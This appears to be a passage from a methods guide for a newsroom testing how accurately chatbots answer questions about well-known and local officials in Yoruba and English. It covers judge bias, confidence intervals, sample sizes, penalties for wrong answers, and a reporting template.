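If a program has to mark thousands of answers, people can check a sample and use it to correct the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this approach for AI judges. The sample provides two figures. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the program marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The correction is:

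true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the pilot, the program marked 20 of the 30 right answers about local officials as right, so its sensitivity was 0.667. It marked all 20 wrong answers as wrong, so its specificity was 1. Dividing the measured accuracy of 0.40 by 0.667 gives a corrected accuracy of 0.60.

The newsroom has to estimate both figures separately for each group. The program made no errors on well-known officials, so using the figures for that group for everyone would have left the local score at 40%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that testers comparing models must justify using one set of correction figures for all of them. The corrected score is less certain than the raw one because the sample that people checked has its own sampling error.

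### AI judges that lack the same knowledge

Many testers now use a language model to mark answers, because it can recognise different wordings of the same fact. Without a reference answer, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. If its training data did not cover the village official, it can assess only whether an answer sounds plausible, and may pass the invented answers the test should catch.

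Supplying the true answer solves much of this problem, but some judges ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had 13 models mark answers against them. A judge following instructions would accept any answer that matched the reference it received. The table shows how often four of the judges marked correctly when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

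| Judge | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, replaced | Science, original reference | Science, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 70.9% | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 99.5% | 86.5% | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.7% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges often rejected answers that matched the supplied reference because those answers contradicted what the judges had learned. Larger models were not consistently better, and detailed instructions or worked examples did not solve the problem. GPT-5 was almost unaffected, so the reliability of the verdicts depends heavily on which model is the judge.

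The judges overrode the reference more often when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. A judge given the right reference may therefore follow it more reliably when marking answers about local officials than about national ones. If a well-known minister has recently been replaced, the judge might reject the new minister's name because it learned the old one. That would lower the tool's score on well-known officials and make the gap between them and obscure ones look too small.

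An AI judge can agree with people on most answers and still be biased. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human markers on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 10.8% of all answers when the markers had accepted them, and accepted 0.9% when the markers had rejected them. It therefore gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, while the markers gave it 72.0%. The judge tended to reject correct answers that lacked detail, and such answers could be common for little-documented subjects.

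Judges are also less dependable in small languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study of five AI judges in 25 languages that found average agreement of about 0.3, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was lower still in low-resource languages, even for judges trained for multilingual use.

Few researchers have examined the problem closely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned AI judges. Only 33 used them to evaluate answers in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of those relied on a single judge, and human checking was often inadequate. For a test of 600 short answers, the newsroom can avoid these problems by having Yoruba speakers mark every answer.

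### Deciding how many cases to test

The corrected pilot score of 60% rests on only 50 answers. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the resulting uncertainty, depends on the observed share *p* and the number of cases *n*:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a chatbot correctly answers 30 of 50 questions about local officials, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 46% to 72% (*z* = 1.96). Its true accuracy on such questions could be below half or nearly three-quarters.

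A more common formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly on small groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. If a tool gets 10 out of 10 cases right, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 10 cases are enough to prove the tool perfect. The Wilson interval for the same result is 72% to 100%.

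Comparing two groups takes more cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working out beforehand whether a test is large enough to detect the difference in question. For true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 80% from 70% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 cases per group. Telling 80% from 75% requires about 1,090, and telling 90% from 60% requires about 30. The pilot was therefore large enough to detect a 30-point gap but too small to measure it well. The newsroom decides that a 10-point gap would matter to its reporters, so it tests 300 officials in each group.

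Asking several questions about each official adds less information than it seems to, because a chatbot that answers one question about someone correctly is likely to answer others correctly too. With *m* questions per official and a correlation of ρ between their results, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five questions per official and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the newsroom would need about 640 questions per group instead of 290. Asking one question about each of many officials is more efficient.

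Asking the same questions in two languages can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a chatbot gets 65% of the questions right in both languages, 15% right only in English and 5% right only in Yoruba. It scores 80% in English and 70% in Yoruba, and the gap comes entirely from the 20% of questions it gets right in only one language. The variance of the difference is 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19, compared with 0.37 if each language had a separate set of questions. About 150 questions asked in both languages are then enough to detect the gap.

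Testing many groups or tools makes chance findings more likely. If a tester compares 20 languages with English and none truly differs, testing at the 5% level still produces one false gap on average. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that calculates intervals and corrects for multiple comparisons. When its developers reanalysed a public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction.

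A buyer should be equally careful with close competition results. When Xie and colleagues resampled the test clips from their voice-detection contest 5,000 times, the winner came first every time, but the second- and third-place systems, separated by 0.04 points, swapped places in 37% of the resamples. Their minimum of 20 genuine and 20 fake clips per language is enough for an average over many languages but too few for a reliable result in any one of them. A detector that wrongly flags 4 of 20 genuine clips could have a false alarm rate anywhere from 8% to 42%.

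### Scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

The newsroom runs the larger test on the original chatbot, A, and on a more cautious rival, B. Each chatbot answers 300 questions about well-known officials and 300 about local ones. The last column gives one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and minus three for a wrong answer.

| Chatbot and officials | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Points |
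|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well known | 270 | 18 | 12 | 96% | 94% | 216 |
| A, local | 180 | 84 | 36 | 88% | 68% | −72 |
| B, well known | 240 | 6 | 54 | 82% | 98% | 222 |
| B, local | 120 | 12 | 168 | 44% | 91% | 84 |

A gives 180 right answers about local officials and B gives 120, but A also gives seven times as many wrong answers as B. A test that counted only right answers would rank A first and reward it for guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

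They propose a penalty based on how sure a user needs to be. If an answer is worth giving only when its chance of being right is above *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a probability *p* of being right then earns, on average:

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

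This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.75. A chatbot that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

The choice of threshold can change which tool scores higher. On local officials, A scores 180 − 84*k* points and B scores 120 − 12*k*, where *k* is the penalty. The scores are equal when *k* is 0.83, a threshold of about 45%. A is better for someone who wants leads to follow up and can tolerate being wrong more than half the time. B is better for a reporter who needs to be at least 75% sure. A's score is negative at that threshold, so this reporter would be better off with no answers about local officials than with A's.

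Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions to the model. A tester can then repeat the questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, and see whether the tool abstains more as the penalty rises. A higher penalty may not make it abstain more. In experiments by Zong and colleagues, raising the penalty barely changed how often GPT-5 mini was wrong.

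### Averaging by case and by group

An overall score can weight every case equally or every group equally. At *t* = 0.75, A earns 0.72 points per question about well-known officials and −0.24 per question about local ones. B earns 0.74 per question about well-known officials and 0.28 per question about local ones.

| Chatbot | Average by case (95% and 5%) | Average by group (50% and 50%) | Worse group |
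|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The two chatbots score similarly on the average by case, which reflects the newsroom's typical question. The average by group gives each question about a local official 19 times as much weight as one about a well-known official, and on this measure B scores more than twice as high as A. Neither average shows that A does harm on local officials, so the newsroom should always publish the separate results as well. When there are many small groups, the lowest score should also be interpreted cautiously, because the worst of 50 noisy results will look bad partly by chance.

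Results for a deepfake detector should show false alarms and misses separately. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 genuine and 100 fake recordings in each of two languages. In English it makes 10 false alarms and 10 misses, while in Yoruba it makes 19 false alarms and one miss. It is 90% accurate in both languages, but it flags almost twice as many genuine recordings as fake in Yoruba. A test with only fakes, such as the one by Borodin and colleagues in 66 languages, can't measure false alarms.

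### Ruling out other explanations

A gap between groups may still have nothing to do with obscurity. A common cause is that one group gets a larger share of hard questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of questions about parties right and 70% of those about dates, regardless of the official. If 80% of the questions about well-known people concern parties and the rest concern dates, it scores 90% on them. If only 20% of the questions about local people concern parties, it scores 75% on those. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of party and date questions. The newsroom avoided this by using each template equally often, and it should also compare the groups within each template.

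The answers to some questions are easy to guess. Datta and colleagues dropped questions about which continent a place is on because Antarctica was the answer to more than half of them. Similarly, a chatbot could do well on councillors' parties by always naming the party that dominates the district. To measure how well such guessing works, the newsroom can repeat each question with the name replaced by "a councillor in this district" or "a minister in this government".

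Suppose the chatbot still gets 20% of the local questions right and 5% of those about well-known people. If it guesses at these rates whenever it lacks a fact, then it knows a share *k* of the answers, where:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × guessing rate

A's score of 60% on local officials implies that it knows 50% of the answers, and its 90% on well-known ones implies that it knows about 89%. The gap in knowledge is about 39 points, wider than the 30-point gap in scores, because lucky guesses raised the lower score more. The calculation is rough because the chatbot also abstains from some questions.

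Tests of voice detectors need fakes of equal quality in every language. Otherwise, a detector may seem to work well in a small language only because the fakes are crude. To compare two languages, the tester can record bilingual speakers reading equivalent sentences in each, then clone their voices with one program that supports both. Native listeners who don't know which clips are fake should then rate how natural they sound. If the fakes in the smaller language are easier to spot by ear, the tester should compare only clips with similar ratings.

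Genuine and fake recordings should also go through the same phones, rooms and messaging apps, so that a detector cannot tell them apart by sound quality alone. Xie and colleagues changed the volume, speed or sampling rate of about 20% of their genuine test clips and 23% of their fakes, using the same ranges for both, so these changes did little to reveal which clips were fake.

Test speakers should not appear in the detector's training data, or the detector may recognise their voices. Xie and colleagues kept training and test speakers apart for every source except Common Voice, where they found 18 people in both. A buyer usually cannot check a commercial detector's training data, but recordings made specially for the test are unlikely to be in it.

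### A reporting template

A short table is enough for another newsroom to judge whether the result applies to its own work. This one shows the results for chatbot A, with invented details where the example gives none.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Chatbot A, version and test dates, web search off |
| Kind of obscurity | Number of articles naming the official in four newspaper archives, counted before the test |
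| Groups | Well known: 500 articles or more. Local: 15 or fewer |
| Source of cases | Official registers, sampled at random, 300 people per group |
| Cases dropped for conflicting or missing records | Well known: 4. Local: 41 |
| Questions | One per person in Yoruba, from three templates used equally |
| True answers | Two staff members using separate records, with the date of each answer |
| Marking | Yoruba speakers marked all 600 answers |
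| Well-known officials | 270 right, 18 wrong, 12 abstained; 90% right (interval 86% to 93%) |
| Local officials | 180 right, 84 wrong, 36 abstained; 60% right (interval 54% to 65%) |
| Gap in right answers | 30 points (interval 23 to 36) |
| Points per question at *t* = 0.75 | Well known: 0.72. Local: −0.24 |
| Right with names removed | Well known: 5%. Local: 20% |
| Not tested | Other languages, web search, people who hold no office |

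The 41 dropped cases matter because the chatbot may do even worse on officials whose records are missing. For a detector, the tester would replace the rows on right answers with rows for false alarms among genuine recordings and misses among fakes. The tester would also add rows for the threshold, the programs that made the fakes, and the phones and apps that carried the recordings.
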